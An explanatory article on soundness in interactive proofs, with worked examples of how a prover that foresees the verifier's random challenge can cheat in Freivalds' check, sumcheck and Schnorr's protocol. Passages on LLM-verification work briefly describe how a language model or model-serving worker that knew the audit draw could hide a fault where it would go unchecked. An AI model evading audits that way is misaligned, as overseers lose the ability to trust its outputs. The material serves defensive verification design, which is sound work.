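# Verifier randomness and soundness when the prover can predict or simulate the verifier

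## Interactive proofs and the verifier's random choices

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. The verifier has little computing time, while the prover may have any amount of computing power and may lie. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of which problems computers can solve within limits of time and memory. Engineers now use protocols derived from it in electronic voting and cryptocurrencies, and to check outsourced computations. In the basic form, the verifier draws random bits, called coins, which determine at least part of what it asks. Some of the derived protocols have no live verifier and compute the questions from the prover's own messages by a fixed public rule.

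Two papers at the same 1985 conference introduced interactive proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where a listener can interrupt at a doubtful step. Writing the book is much harder because it has to answer every possible question in advance. László Babai independently arrived at a similar model, with King Arthur as the verifier and the wizard Merlin as the prover. Babai and Moran (1988) describe the two motives as nearly opposite, since Babai wanted the smallest extension of written proof that would cover certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser and colleagues hoped to capture everything that a weak party could efficiently verify. The models also differ in whether the prover sees the results of the verifier's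 coin tosses.

### A taste test

Arora and Barak (2007) give an everyday example in *Computational Complexity*. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste, and Arthur wants to check. Marla turns her back while Arthur pours Coke into one unmarked cup and Pepsi into another, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times, and Arthur believes her only if she is right every time.

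Marla is the prover and Arthur the verifier. Each arrangement of the cups is a challenge, meaning a message from the verifier that depends on its coin flips, and the full list of arrangements and answers is the transcript. The test is complete because Marla will pass if she can taste the difference, and sound because she will almost certainly fail if she can't. If the two cups taste the same to her, she guesses each arrangement correctly with probability 1/2. The soundness error of the test is the probability that she guesses all 50 correctly, which is 2^(-50), or roughly one in 10^15.

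Marla may know exactly how Arthur runs the test, including that he flips a fair coin to decide whether the Coke goes on the left or the right. This doesn't improve her chances of passing. But if she saw how the coin landed, she would know where the Coke was and could pass without tasting anything.

### Soundness and the order of its quantifiers

Let x be a claim and L the set of true claims of one kind, such as all true statements of the form "these two graphs are different". The verifier's program V must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. V computes each of its messages from x, its coins r and the prover's answers so far. A strategy for the prover is a function that takes x and the messages received so far and returns the next answer. Together, x, r and the strategy determine the transcript and the verdict.

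A protocol has soundness error at most ε if

*for every x not in L, and for every prover strategy P\*, the probability over r that V accepts x after interacting with P\* is at most ε.*

Completeness is the matching condition for true claims. It requires that for every x in L, some honest strategy P makes V accept always, or at least with high probability. Goldreich (2007), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, sets ε at 1/2, and Arora and Barak set it at 1/3. The choice hardly matters because repetition can reduce the error from either value.

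The order of the phrases in the definition matters. V comes first because the definition is about a particular program, followed by the false claim, the strategy P\*, and finally the coins r. P\* may therefore depend on V in any way, but not on r. The bound ε holds even against a prover that has read V's source code and searched without limit for the best way to fool it. Arora and Barak point out that such a best strategy can be computed from V's program with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time, so a prover without limits can play it. Babai and Moran likewise make the rule that declares the winner "known in advance to both players" and assume that Merlin plays optimally.

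Suppose the order were reversed, so that the condition read "with probability at most ε over r, there is some strategy P\* that makes V accept." The taste test would fail this condition. For any sequence of 50 arrangements, one possible strategy for Marla is to recite the 50 correct answers, so a suitable P\* exists however the coins land, and the probability rises from 2^(-50) to 1. Arthur's procedure and coins stay the same, and the only change is that the strategy is chosen after the toss.

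P\* can respond to every challenge it has received and plan its later false answers around them, but it cannot respond to a challenge that the verifier has not yet sent. Tossing its own coins does not help the prover, because a randomised prover is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture. Only the verifier's randomness matters. In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) drew the practical consequence that the verifier need not trust the prover or know its program, as long as the verifier can trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

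Testing against particular provers cannot establish ε, because ε is a maximum over all conceivable strategies. Establishing it requires a proof, and such proofs can contain errors. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, list several published systems with faulty analyses, including one whose stated cheating probability was lower than the real one. In response, they used a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, to confirm the soundness of the widely used sumcheck protocol.

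### Why a deterministic verifier gains nothing by asking

It is natural to wonder whether the coins are really necessary. Perhaps a clever sequence of fixed questions would do.

NP is the baseline for comparison here. A set L is in NP if every x in L has a certificate, meaning a proof of length polynomial in the length of x that a deterministic polynomial-time procedure can check, while no x outside L has one. For example, a satisfying assignment is a certificate for the claim that a formula is satisfiable. An NP proof is a trivial interactive proof in which the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it without tossing coins.

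Suppose that V tosses no coins but may ask as many questions as its running time allows. Its first question depends only on x, and each later question depends only on x and the prover's earlier answers, so the prover can work out the entire conversation in advance and send the transcript in one message. V then checks that each question in the transcript is the one it would have asked at that point, and that it would have accepted at the end. The transcript is short because V runs in polynomial time. No false x has an accepting transcript, because a prover could otherwise give the answers from that transcript in a live conversation and V would accept with certainty, contradicting soundness. Deterministic interactive proofs therefore cover exactly NP, a result that Arora and Barak prove in a few lines. Goldreich concludes more generally that there is no point in interacting with a party whose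 moves are easy to predict.

A deterministic verifier that checks a certificate is perfectly sound, whatever the prover knows. For claims that have no short certificate, however, any fixed list of questions either fails to convince the verifier of some true claims or can be passed by a prover with a false one. A prover that knows a deterministic verifier's program also knows what it will ask. If the verifier uses coin flips to choose its questions, the prover can no longer predict them from the program alone.

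Leshkowitz (2017), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, calls a logarithmic amount of randomness "clearly useless", and counting the possible conversations shows why. With r coins there are 2^r possible outcomes. If r is c·log₂(n), where n is the length of the claim and c is a constant, then 2^r is n^c, which is only polynomial. For a claim of 1,000 bits, 20 coins give about a million outcomes. The prover can write out one transcript for each outcome and send them all. The verifier checks that each transcript matches what its program would do with those coins, and that the prover gave the same answer wherever it had seen the same messages. It then counts the accepting transcripts. For a false claim, at most a fraction ε of the transcripts in a consistent collection can be accepting, since a higher fraction would give the prover a strategy that beats the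 soundness bound. The collection is therefore a written proof, and the claim is in NP. With 1,000 coins the argument fails, because the prover would have to write out 2^1000 transcripts, a 302-digit number.

Leshkowitz's main theorem gives a more precise relation between coins and rounds. Any interactive proof that uses r coins has an equivalent with on the order of r/log n rounds, however many rounds the original had.

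Interactive proofs also reduce to NP if the verifier tosses coins but never accepts a false claim, for any coins and any prover. *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) shows that the prover can then send a coin sequence together with an accepting conversation that uses it. The verifier checks that its program would have produced its messages from those coins. By completeness, many such conversations exist for a true claim, but none exist for a false one. The verifier can let the prover pick the coins because no choice could mislead it. Any protocol that goes beyond NP must therefore have unlucky coin sequences for some false claims, on which a suitable prover would succeed. Its soundness depends on these sequences being rare and on the prover being unable to influence whether one comes up.

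Furer and colleagues also prove that every interactive proof can be converted into one with perfect completeness, in which the honest prover never fails. They add that perfect completeness holds however poor the verifier's random coins are. Bad randomness can therefore harm such a protocol only by helping a dishonest prover.

When the verifier has enough coins and a small error is tolerated, the class IP of all sets with interactive proofs equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no separate limit on time. PSPACE includes claims such as "no assignment satisfies this formula", and complexity theorists widely believe that some true claims of this kind have no short written proof.

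### Driving the error down

A soundness error of 1/2 is too high to be useful by itself, but repetition reduces it. The verifier runs the protocol k times, with independent coins for each run, and accepts only if it accepts in every run. If one run has error ε, then k runs have error at most ε^k.

The soundness bound holds for every P\*, so it also covers a cheating prover that remembers earlier runs and adapts to them. Its behavior in the next run is still a strategy for a single run. Because the verifier's new coins are independent of the earlier runs, the prover passes the next run with probability at most ε, whatever happened before, and passes all k runs with probability at most ε^k. At ε = 1/2, 20 runs bring the error below one in a million and 40 runs below one in a trillion, so the work grows in proportion to k while the error falls exponentially. If honest provers sometimes fail,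 the verifier accepts by majority vote instead. In interactive proofs, the verifier can also hold all the runs at once to save rounds, but the analysis is then harder because a cheating prover can base its answers in one run on the challenges in another.

Babai and Moran illustrate how strong randomised evidence can be with a test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. Each application of the test has a better than even chance of exposing a composite number, so the chance that a composite number passes 1,000 independent applications is below 2^(-1000). This is far less than the chance of multiple hardware failures or of a cosmic ray flipping a critical bit. But they note that the evidence is valid only if the verifier tosses the coins. A log of 1,000 passed tests is weak evidence for a third party who cannot tell whether somebody picked the test values to suit the answer.

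As a partial remedy, they suggest that if everyone agreed on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, it could serve as Arthur's first move, and Merlin's reply would be worth recording for later generations. The remedy fails for protocols in which Arthur must toss coins after Merlin has spoken, probably because Merlin could read the published string beforehand and fit his first statement to it.

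### Terms from cryptography

An interactive proof must be sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while an interactive argument must be sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, explains that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, as long as finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. Most deployed systems accept this weaker guarantee to get shorter messages or faster checking.

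A commitment is a short message that, like a sealed envelope, fixes a value that its sender can later reveal but not change. Protocols use commitments to make a prover settle its answer before the challenge arrives. When commitments are shorter than the values they fix, some values must share a commitment, because there are more values than commitments. An unbounded prover could find two such values, so protocols that rely on short commitments are usually arguments.

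A hash function maps long strings to short ones. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, so hash functions are often used in commitments and, in some systems, to generate challenges. Complexity theorists more often work with a family of hash functions, from which the verifier picks one at random. Arora and Barak stress that this choice must be independent of the data. When the outputs are short enough, every fixed hash function sends some large set of inputs to a single output, and anyone who knows the function in advance can choose inputs from that set.

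Arithmetic modulo a prime q keeps only the remainder after division by q, so 5 + 4 equals 2 modulo 7. This leaves only q numbers, so the verifier can pick one uniformly at random. The usual rules of algebra still hold, including division by anything except zero, so two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d of the q numbers. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial and the verifier compares it with the right one at a random point, the two match with probability at most d/q, as long as the prover sent the polynomial before it could know the point.

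## What a prover can do when it knows the challenge in advance

The definition of soundness lets a cheating prover depend on the verifier's program but not on its random coins. Three small protocols, worked with numbers, show why soundness needs this restriction. In each, a cheating prover that knows the program and the distribution of the questions fails at least half the time, but one that knows the next question in advance can get the verifier to accept a false statement.

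### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product with about 3n² multiplications, or three million. The verifier has the matrices A and B and the prover's claimed product C. It picks a random column vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is AB, the two results always match.

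Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover instead claims that the product is C, with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), so one entry is too high by 1 and its neighbor is too low by 1. If the verifier draws r = (1, 0), it computes A(Br) = (19, 43) and Cr = (20, 43), and rejects. If it draws r = (1, 1), the two errors cancel, both sides equal (41, 93), and it accepts. It also rejects with (0, 1) and accepts with (0, 0), so it accepts the false product for two of the four possible vectors.

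A false product passes the check with probability at most 1/2. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry D_ij. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is D_ij·r_j plus terms that depend on the other coordinates of r. Once those coordinates are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes this entry zero. This argument keeps D fixed while r_j varies, so it applies only if the prover chose C without knowing r.

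Drawing the entries of r from all the numbers modulo a prime p lowers the error to 1/p, since at most one of the p values of r_j can now cancel the rest. Katz's *ZK Proofs* states that the d/q bound on agreement between polynomials also holds in several variables. Each entry of Dr has degree 1 in the coordinates of r, so this bound also gives 1/p. With a 31-bit prime, one check misses a false product less than once in a billion times.

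*Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (2017) specifies the order of messages for a related task, in which the prover multiplies one matrix by k different vectors. The verifier sends the matrix and the vectors, the prover returns all k answers, and the verifier draws its random vector only after receiving them. The verifier can use the same random vector to check every answer because the prover returned them all before it was drawn.

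Knowing how the verifier draws r helps the prover a little. If it had claimed the rows (20, 23) and (43, 50), with both errors positive, it would have passed only for r = (0, 0), which has a chance of 1/4. Giving the errors opposite signs raises that chance to 1/2, the most the prover can achieve by knowing only the distribution. If the prover knows that r = (1, 1), it can compute A(Br) = (41, 93), as the verifier will, and return any matrix whose rows add up to 41 and 93, such as (41, 0) and (93, 0). This matrix always passes the check, even though all four entries are wrong and the prover never multiplied A and B.

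*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the test to let a laptop check a server that runs a large language model. The client verifies products of a matrix and a single vector, for which the plain test takes as much work as the multiplication. It therefore draws a sparse challenge, a vector that is zero almost everywhere. Without an error-correcting code, if the answer has 1,000 entries and the challenge has 20 non-zero ones, a single wrong entry goes undetected 98% of the time. The code spreads any error over many positions of a longer vector, so that a sparse challenge probably hits one of them. The model's weights, the code and the precomputed tables are public, and the server lacks only the challenge. When checking a batch, the client saves more work by giving the server part of the checking computation. This reveals the challenge, so the server must return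 its original answers first.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol checks a claimed sum of a polynomial g over all inputs made of zeros and ones. With n variables there are 2^n such inputs, too many for the verifier to sum over by itself. Each round removes one variable, until the verifier only has to evaluate g at one point.

Let g = x₁x₂ + x₁, with all arithmetic modulo 97. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), g equals 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3.

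1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the resulting polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X.
2. The verifier checks that this is a straight line and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, 0 + 3 = 3. It then draws r₁ from the 97 numbers and sends it. Suppose r₁ = 10.
3. The claim to be proved is now that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) equals 3·10 = 30. The prover sends 10 + 10X.
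4. The verifier checks that 10 + 20 = 30, draws r₂, and compares the value of the line at r₂ with g(10, r₂), which it computes without help.

If the prover claims that the sum is 5, it cannot send 3X, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3 and the verifier would reject. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line agrees with 3X for at most one value of r₁. If the verifier draws that value, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. Otherwise, the prover must defend another false sum in the next round, where it again has at most one chance in 97 of succeeding. The total error for this g is therefore at most 2/97. For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, Garvía Bosshard and colleagues verified the bound n·d/q, where q is the number of values the verifier can draw.

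If the prover knows that r₁ will be 10, it needs a line a + bX that meets two conditions. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to 5, so 2a + b = 5, and the line must equal 3X at 10, so a + 10b = 30. Modulo 97, the solution is a = 47 and b = 8, so the prover sends 47 + 8X. The verifier computes 47 + 55 = 102, which is 5 modulo 97, so the check passes. It then sends 10 and evaluates the line there, getting 127, which is 30 modulo 97. This is the correct value for the next round, so the prover follows the protocol honestly from here on and passes every remaining check. The lines 47 + 8X and 3X agree only at 10, so a prover that had guessed r₁ = 10 would succeed in this round with probability 1/97.

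The trick works for 96 of the 97 values of r₁. The exception is 49, which is one half modulo 97, since 2·49 = 98. A line's value at one half is half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so if the prover claims 5, the verifier's first check forces its line to take the value 51 at 49, where the true value is 50. When r₁ is 49, this prover would need to know r₂ as well.

An unpredictable challenge protects the verifier only if the rules also limit what the prover may send beforehand, in this case to a straight line. Without that limit, the prover could send 3X + 2(1 − X^96). For every non-zero X, X^96 equals 1 modulo 97, so the extra term is zero everywhere except at 0, where it equals 2. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are therefore 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and it agrees with 3X at 96 of the 97 points. The prover would pass almost every time without knowing anything about r₁.

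### Schnorr's identification protocol

In Schnorr's protocol, a prover shows that it knows a secret exponent x for which g^x = y modulo p, where the prime p and the numbers g and y are public. For large, well-chosen p, no known method finds x from y in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. With p = 23 and g = 2, anyone can find x by hand. The powers of 2 modulo 23 begin 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, so if y = 13, the secret is x = 7. The eleventh power is 1 and the sequence then repeats, so exponents count modulo 11.

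The verifier's test differs slightly from those in the earlier examples. The verifier already knows that 13 is a power of 2, and tests whether the prover knows the exponent. Soundness here means that a prover who doesn't know the exponent will probably fail.

The prover picks a random k and sends a = g^k. The verifier sends a challenge e between 0 and 10. The prover answers with z = k + e·x modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if g^z = a·y^e modulo 23. With k = 3, the first message is 8. For e = 5, the answer is 3 + 5·7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Working modulo 23, the verifier computes 2^5 ≡ 9 and 8·13^5 ≡ 8·4 ≡ 9. It accepts because the two values match.

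A cheater that knows the challenge will be 5 can run the protocol backwards. It picks the answer first, say z = 4, and then solves the verifier's equation for a. Since 2^4 = 16 and 13^5 = 4 modulo 23, a must be 16/4 = 4. The cheater sends a = 4, receives the challenge 5 and answers z = 4. The verifier finds 16 on both sides and accepts, although the cheater never used the secret 7.

If the challenge turned out to be 6, the correct answer for a = 4 would be 0. In a group of realistic size, the cheater cannot work this out, because anyone who can answer two challenges for the same first message can compute the secret. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020) uses this fact in a security proof to extract the secret from a successful prover. The prover is run until it answers, returned to just after its first message, and sent a different challenge. Dividing the difference between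 the two answers by the difference between the challenges gives the secret x. In the small example, the honest prover that sent 8 would answer 5 to the challenge 5, and 6 to the challenge 2. Dividing 5 − 6 by 5 − 2 modulo 11 gives 7.

A cheater can therefore prepare an answer for only one of the eleven challenges, so it passes with probability 1/11. With 128-bit challenges, this falls to about 2^(-128), as long as finding the exponent remains infeasible. Neither bound holds if the prover already knows the verifier's next challenge.

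### Fixing the message before the challenge

In all three protocols, the verifier checks an equation that contains both the prover's message and the challenge. If a wrong message is fixed first, few challenges satisfy the equation, and the soundness proof counts them. A cheater who already knows the challenge can use school algebra to find one of the many wrong messages that satisfy the equation for that challenge.

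The verifier should therefore draw the challenge only after the prover has committed to its message. A challenge drawn earlier would work as well if it stayed perfectly secret, but it could leak, so drawing it late is safer. A prover that can narrow the challenge to a few likely values also has a better chance of cheating, one that improves as the number of values shrinks.

Sometimes the verifier only needs to hold the object under review. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organizer who checks a conference schedule written by a language model. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between two sessions with the same speaker, then draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. With 200 requirements and one conflict, a single draw finds the conflict with probability 1/200, whatever the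 model replies. If the model had known the draw before it wrote the schedule, it could have put the conflict somewhere else.

If a message is too long to send, the prover can send a commitment that binds it to the message. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a protocol for checking a neural network's computations, has the prover calculate a matrix product and send only a short commitment to it. The verifier draws two random vectors after receiving the commitment, and the prover must then show that the committed matrix gives the right value at the point those vectors define.

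A commitment binds the prover only if there is exactly one. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a language model's computation into chunks and has the worker that runs the model commit to the values passed between them. A model with 70 billion parameters has 163 chunks. The verifier always checks the first and last, and draws three of the other 161 after the worker has committed. A single false chunk among those 161 is checked with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%, so it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 95% chance of checking it. But a worker that knew the three chunks in advance could put the fault in any of the remaining 158, where it would never be checked.

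Lim and Yong point out that a worker could gain nearly the same advantage by registering many sets of commitments before the challenge is drawn and choosing among them afterwards. They therefore require the auditor to accept only one set per request and to tie any retry to the original request. The worker can still refuse to answer an unfavorable challenge, so the auditor needs a policy that does not treat a refusal as a pass.

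### Sending all the coins at once

In a protocol with several rounds, the rule applies to each round separately. If the verifier sent all its coins at the start, it could receive the whole proof in a single message, but the prover could then choose every part of the proof knowing all the challenges. In sumcheck, for example, a verifier that sent r₁ = 10 and r₂ at the start would receive 47 + 8X from a cheating prover as the first line of the proof.

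Gil and Parter (2025) answer the question for a less obvious case in *Distributed Interactive Proofs for Planarity with Log-Star Communication*. The nodes of a network act as the verifier and check whether the network can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines. Much of this check consists of testing whether two long bit strings, spread over two paths in the network, are equal. The test treats each string as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates both polynomials at a random point r₁ modulo a prime q₁. If the strings differ, the values probably differ too.

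The prover tells the nodes on both paths what r₁ is, so the nodes must also check that it told both paths the same number. r₁ is also a string of bits, though a far shorter one, so they can run the same test on it with a new random point r₂ and a much smaller prime q₂. Repeating the reduction shrinks the problem quickly but adds rounds.

Suppose the nodes revealed r₁ and r₂ together. A prover with two unequal strings gives the first path the true r₁ and searches for a different number r′ for the second. The second string's polynomial at r′ must equal the first string's polynomial at r₁, and the second test, at the point r₂, must fail to distinguish r′ from r₁. The number of solutions to the first condition can be as large as the length of the string. For million-bit strings, that is up to a million candidates, while q₂ is only in the thousands, so when candidates are plentiful, one of them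 very likely meets the second condition.

When the rounds run in order, the prover must send r′ before the nodes draw r₂. It can still choose r′ to satisfy the first condition, but r′ and r₁ are then fixed, different strings, and a fresh r₂ will probably distinguish them. The nodes keep no coins secret, since they send each one to the prover as soon as they draw it, and they lose soundness only if they send one too early.

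### Zero-knowledge simulators choose the challenge first

Knowing the challenge in advance also has a legitimate use in the definition of zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In Schnorr's protocol, for instance, the verifier should learn nothing about the exponent x that it could not have worked out alone. Cryptographers make this precise by requiring a simulator, an efficient program that produces transcripts that look like those of real runs without having the witness (the secret an honest prover uses, here x). If anyone can generate such transcripts without the secret, seeing a real one cannot reveal it.

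For a verifier that follows the rules, the simulator for Schnorr's protocol is the cheater described above. It picks e and z at random and computes the a that fits. In the example with p = 23, there are 11·11 = 121 transcripts that satisfy the verifier's equation. A real run and the simulator both produce each of these with probability 1/121, because k and e are random and determine z in a real run, while e and z are random and determine a in the simulator. No test on the three numbers can therefore distinguish a simulated transcript from a real one. For example, the cheater's transcript, with first message 4, challenge 5 and answer 4, is the same one an honest prover with k = 2 would have produced.

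A dishonest verifier may choose its challenge after seeing the first message, so the simulator has to guess the challenge in advance. *LWE-based Identification Schemes* (2011) gives the simulation procedure for a protocol with three possible challenges.

The simulator predicts one of the three challenges, prepares commitments that will pass it, and runs the verifier to see which challenge it sends. If the prediction was wrong, the simulator discards the attempt and starts again. Some of its commitments contain only random values, but the transcript never shows this because the predicted challenge does not require the prover to open them. In *A new zero-knowledge code based identification scheme with reduced communication* (2011), the simulator predicts one of two challenges in the same way, so it needs about twice as many rounds as the real protocol.

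A simulator has almost no chance of guessing a 128-bit challenge. In *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party*, the simulator instead runs the other party until the challenge appears, rewinds that party to the start, and sends a first message built for that challenge. This works only if the other party then sends the same challenge again. To address this, the paper suggests an equivocable commitment, which the simulator, unlike an ordinary sender, can open to a different value after seeing what the other party committed to.

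A simulator can produce convincing transcripts without the secret only if it can choose the verifier's challenge or take back its own first message after seeing a challenge it cannot answer. A prover in a live run can do neither, so the simulator's existence does not destroy soundness. If the simulator could succeed in a single forward run against an honest verifier, a cheating prover could use the same program.

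A transcript alone is therefore poor evidence for anyone who was not there. The verifier in Schnorr's protocol has good reason to be convinced because it drew e after receiving a. If it shows the three numbers to a colleague, the colleague cannot rule out that someone chose 5 and 4 first and computed a = 4 from them. The log of primality tests that Babai and Moran discussed has the same weakness.

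To convince the colleague, the verifier would have to supply evidence of the order of events. Lim and Yong face this problem when a third party reviews an audit later. If the auditor supplied the challenge in a private exchange, the reviewer needs authenticated evidence of that exchange. If the challenge came from a public source of random numbers, a timestamp shows when the number appeared, but the reviewer must also know that the worker's commitments were already binding by then.

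## Private coins and public coins

Sumcheck and Schnorr's protocol are public-coin protocols, because the verifier can send its coins to the prover as soon as it draws them. The taste test is a private-coin protocol, because Arthur's coin flip is the answer to his question and he must hide it. For verifiers that run in polynomial time, any claim that can be proved with private coins can also be proved with public coins, even though private coins seem more powerful because they let the verifier ask questions it already knows the answer to. The standard example is a graph problem for which secrecy at first seems essential.

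### A secret choice between two graphs

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. Two graphs with vertices numbered 1 to n are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a short certificate that the graphs are isomorphic. Nobody knows a short certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic, which requires ruling out all n! renumberings. There is a short interactive proof, however, which *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) presents as similar to the taste test.

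The verifier holds two graphs, G₀ and G₁, which the prover claims are not isomorphic. It flips a coin c to pick one of them, renumbers the vertices of that graph with a random permutation π, and sends the result, H. The prover must say whether H came from G₀ or G₁, and the verifier accepts if the answer matches c.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to only one of the two graphs. A prover with unlimited computing power can find out which, so it always passes. If the claim is false, H could have come from either. Suppose both graphs have vertices 1, 2 and 3, and the only edge is between 1 and 2 in G₀ and between 2 and 3 in G₁. Whichever graph the verifier picked, the one edge in H is equally likely to join 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. H therefore contains no information about c, and any answer is right with probability 1/2. Repeating the protocol with new coins reduces this error, as in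 the taste test.

The prover in this protocol knows the verifier's program, the distribution of its questions and the question H itself. It lacks only the coins the verifier used to choose c and π. If it sees or predicts c, it can send c back and pass every time, even if G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic. Leaking π alone would be just as bad, because the prover could undo the renumbering and see which of the two original graphs appears.

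### A public-coin protocol for the same claim

A public-coin verifier cannot test the prover by asking it to guess a random choice, because the prover sees the verifier's coins. It can instead ask for an object that is much more likely to exist if the claim is true. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) does this by turning graph non-isomorphism into a claim about the size of a set.

Counting the different graphs that renumbering can produce from G₀ or G₁ is not enough to tell whether the two are isomorphic, because symmetry affects the count. Without symmetry, a non-isomorphic pair produces twice as many graphs as an isomorphic pair. But on three vertices, a graph with a single edge has three numbered versions, while a triangle has only one, because renumbering a triangle changes nothing. Together they produce four graphs, only one more than two single-edge graphs produce.

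Katz corrects for this by pairing each graph H with each of its automorphisms, the permutations σ that leave H unchanged. Each of the three single-edge graphs has two automorphisms, swapping the ends of the edge and doing nothing, so together they give six pairs. The triangle has six automorphisms, so it also gives six pairs. The total for a graph on n vertices is always n!, because the number of permutations that produce each numbered version equals the number of automorphisms. Let W be the set of all pairs (H, σ) in which H is isomorphic to G₀ or G₁ and σ is an automorphism of H. W has n! elements if G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic and 2·n! if they are not.

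The prover now has to show that W is the larger size. Listing its elements is out of the question, since 2·n! is already about 5 quintillion for 20 vertices. The verifier instead uses a random hash function to take a sample:

1. The verifier draws a random hash function h with R = 4·n! possible outputs and a random target y among them. It sends both to the prover.
2. The prover looks for a pair (H, σ) in W with h(H, σ) = y. If it finds one, it sends the pair together with a permutation that turns G₀ or G₁ into H.
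3. The verifier checks that the pair hashes to y, that σ leaves H unchanged, and that the permutation does produce H from one of the two graphs.

The hash function must come from a pairwise independent family, in which the outputs for any two different inputs are uniformly random and independent of each other. In Katz's example, h(x) = ax + b, the verifier picks a and b at random from a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. For any two different inputs and any two outputs, exactly one choice of a and b produces both outputs. Any given element of W therefore hashes to the target with probability 1/R, and any two different elements both hash to it with probability 1/R².

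If the graphs are isomorphic, W has n! elements. The probability that at least one of them hits the target is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, n!/(4·n!) = 1/4, so a cheating prover passes with probability at most 1/4.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the same sum is 2·n!/(4·n!) = 1/2, but it counts a case more than once when several elements hit the target. Subtracting the probability that both elements hit, for every pair, removes at least the overcount. There are fewer than (2·n!)²/2 pairs, and each has probability 1/(4·n!)², so the amount subtracted is less than (2·n!)²/(2·(4·n!)²) = 1/8. The honest prover therefore passes with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

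The number of outputs in a practical hash family is usually a power of two. Rounding 4·n! up to the next power of two lowers both provers' chances of success, but the honest prover's chance remains at least 1.5 times the cheater's.

An honest prover often fails a single run of the test, so Bun runs it many times in parallel and accepts if the share of hits exceeds a threshold between the two probabilities. With 3/8 and 1/4, about 1,800 runs are enough to bring both kinds of error below one in a million. Katz instead increases the ratio between the two set sizes. He asks for two elements of W at once and hashes them together, which squares the ratio from 2 to 4. Asking for 40 elements raises it to 2^40. With a single hash function and 2^20·(n!)^40 possible outputs, the probability that a cheater passes and the probability that an honest prover fails are then each at most 2^(-20).

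The verifier keeps no coins private in this protocol, and the prover sees h and y before it sends anything. The bound of 1/4 holds even if the prover searches all of W for a hit. If W contains no hit, the prover cannot find one by knowing the coins. Predicting the coins in advance would not help either once the two graphs are fixed, because the graphs determine W.

The prover must not know the verifier's coins before the claim is fixed. If it could choose the graphs after seeing h and y, it could try one isomorphic pair after another until some W contained a hit. Each pair would have more than a one-in-five chance of producing a hit in a single run of the test.

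### The Goldwasser–Sipser theorem

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that every interactive proof with r rounds can be replaced by a public-coin proof with at most r + 2 rounds. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, interpret this to mean that a verifier does not need to conceal anything in clever questions, because random questions are enough.

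The later theorem that IP equals PSPACE also proves the same conclusion, since its protocol uses only public coins, but this proof does not preserve the number of rounds. Goldwasser and Sipser stay closer to the original protocol and generalise the counting of W.

A private-coin verifier that tosses ℓ coins has 2^ℓ possible coin sequences. If the claim is true, most of these sequences lead the verifier to accept the honest prover, while if it is false, few lead it to accept any given prover. In outline, the prover in the public-coin protocol therefore has to show, by a hash test, that many sequences are accepting.

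In a private-coin protocol, the prover answers without seeing the coins, so all coin sequences that lead to the same question must share one answer. Counting every sequence for which some answer is acceptable would therefore be a mistake. In the graph protocol, for example, every sequence has an acceptable answer, namely c, even if the graphs are isomorphic.

Suppose two graphs have no automorphisms except the identity. The coins c and π have 2·n! possible values. If the graphs are not isomorphic, each value gives a different H, so there are 2·n! questions with one accepting value each. If they are isomorphic, there are only n! questions. Each arises from one value with c = 0 and one with c = 1, so any fixed answer is accepted for only one of the two. Multiplying the number of questions by the number of accepting values per question gives 2·n! in the first case and n! in the second, which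 are again the two sizes of W.

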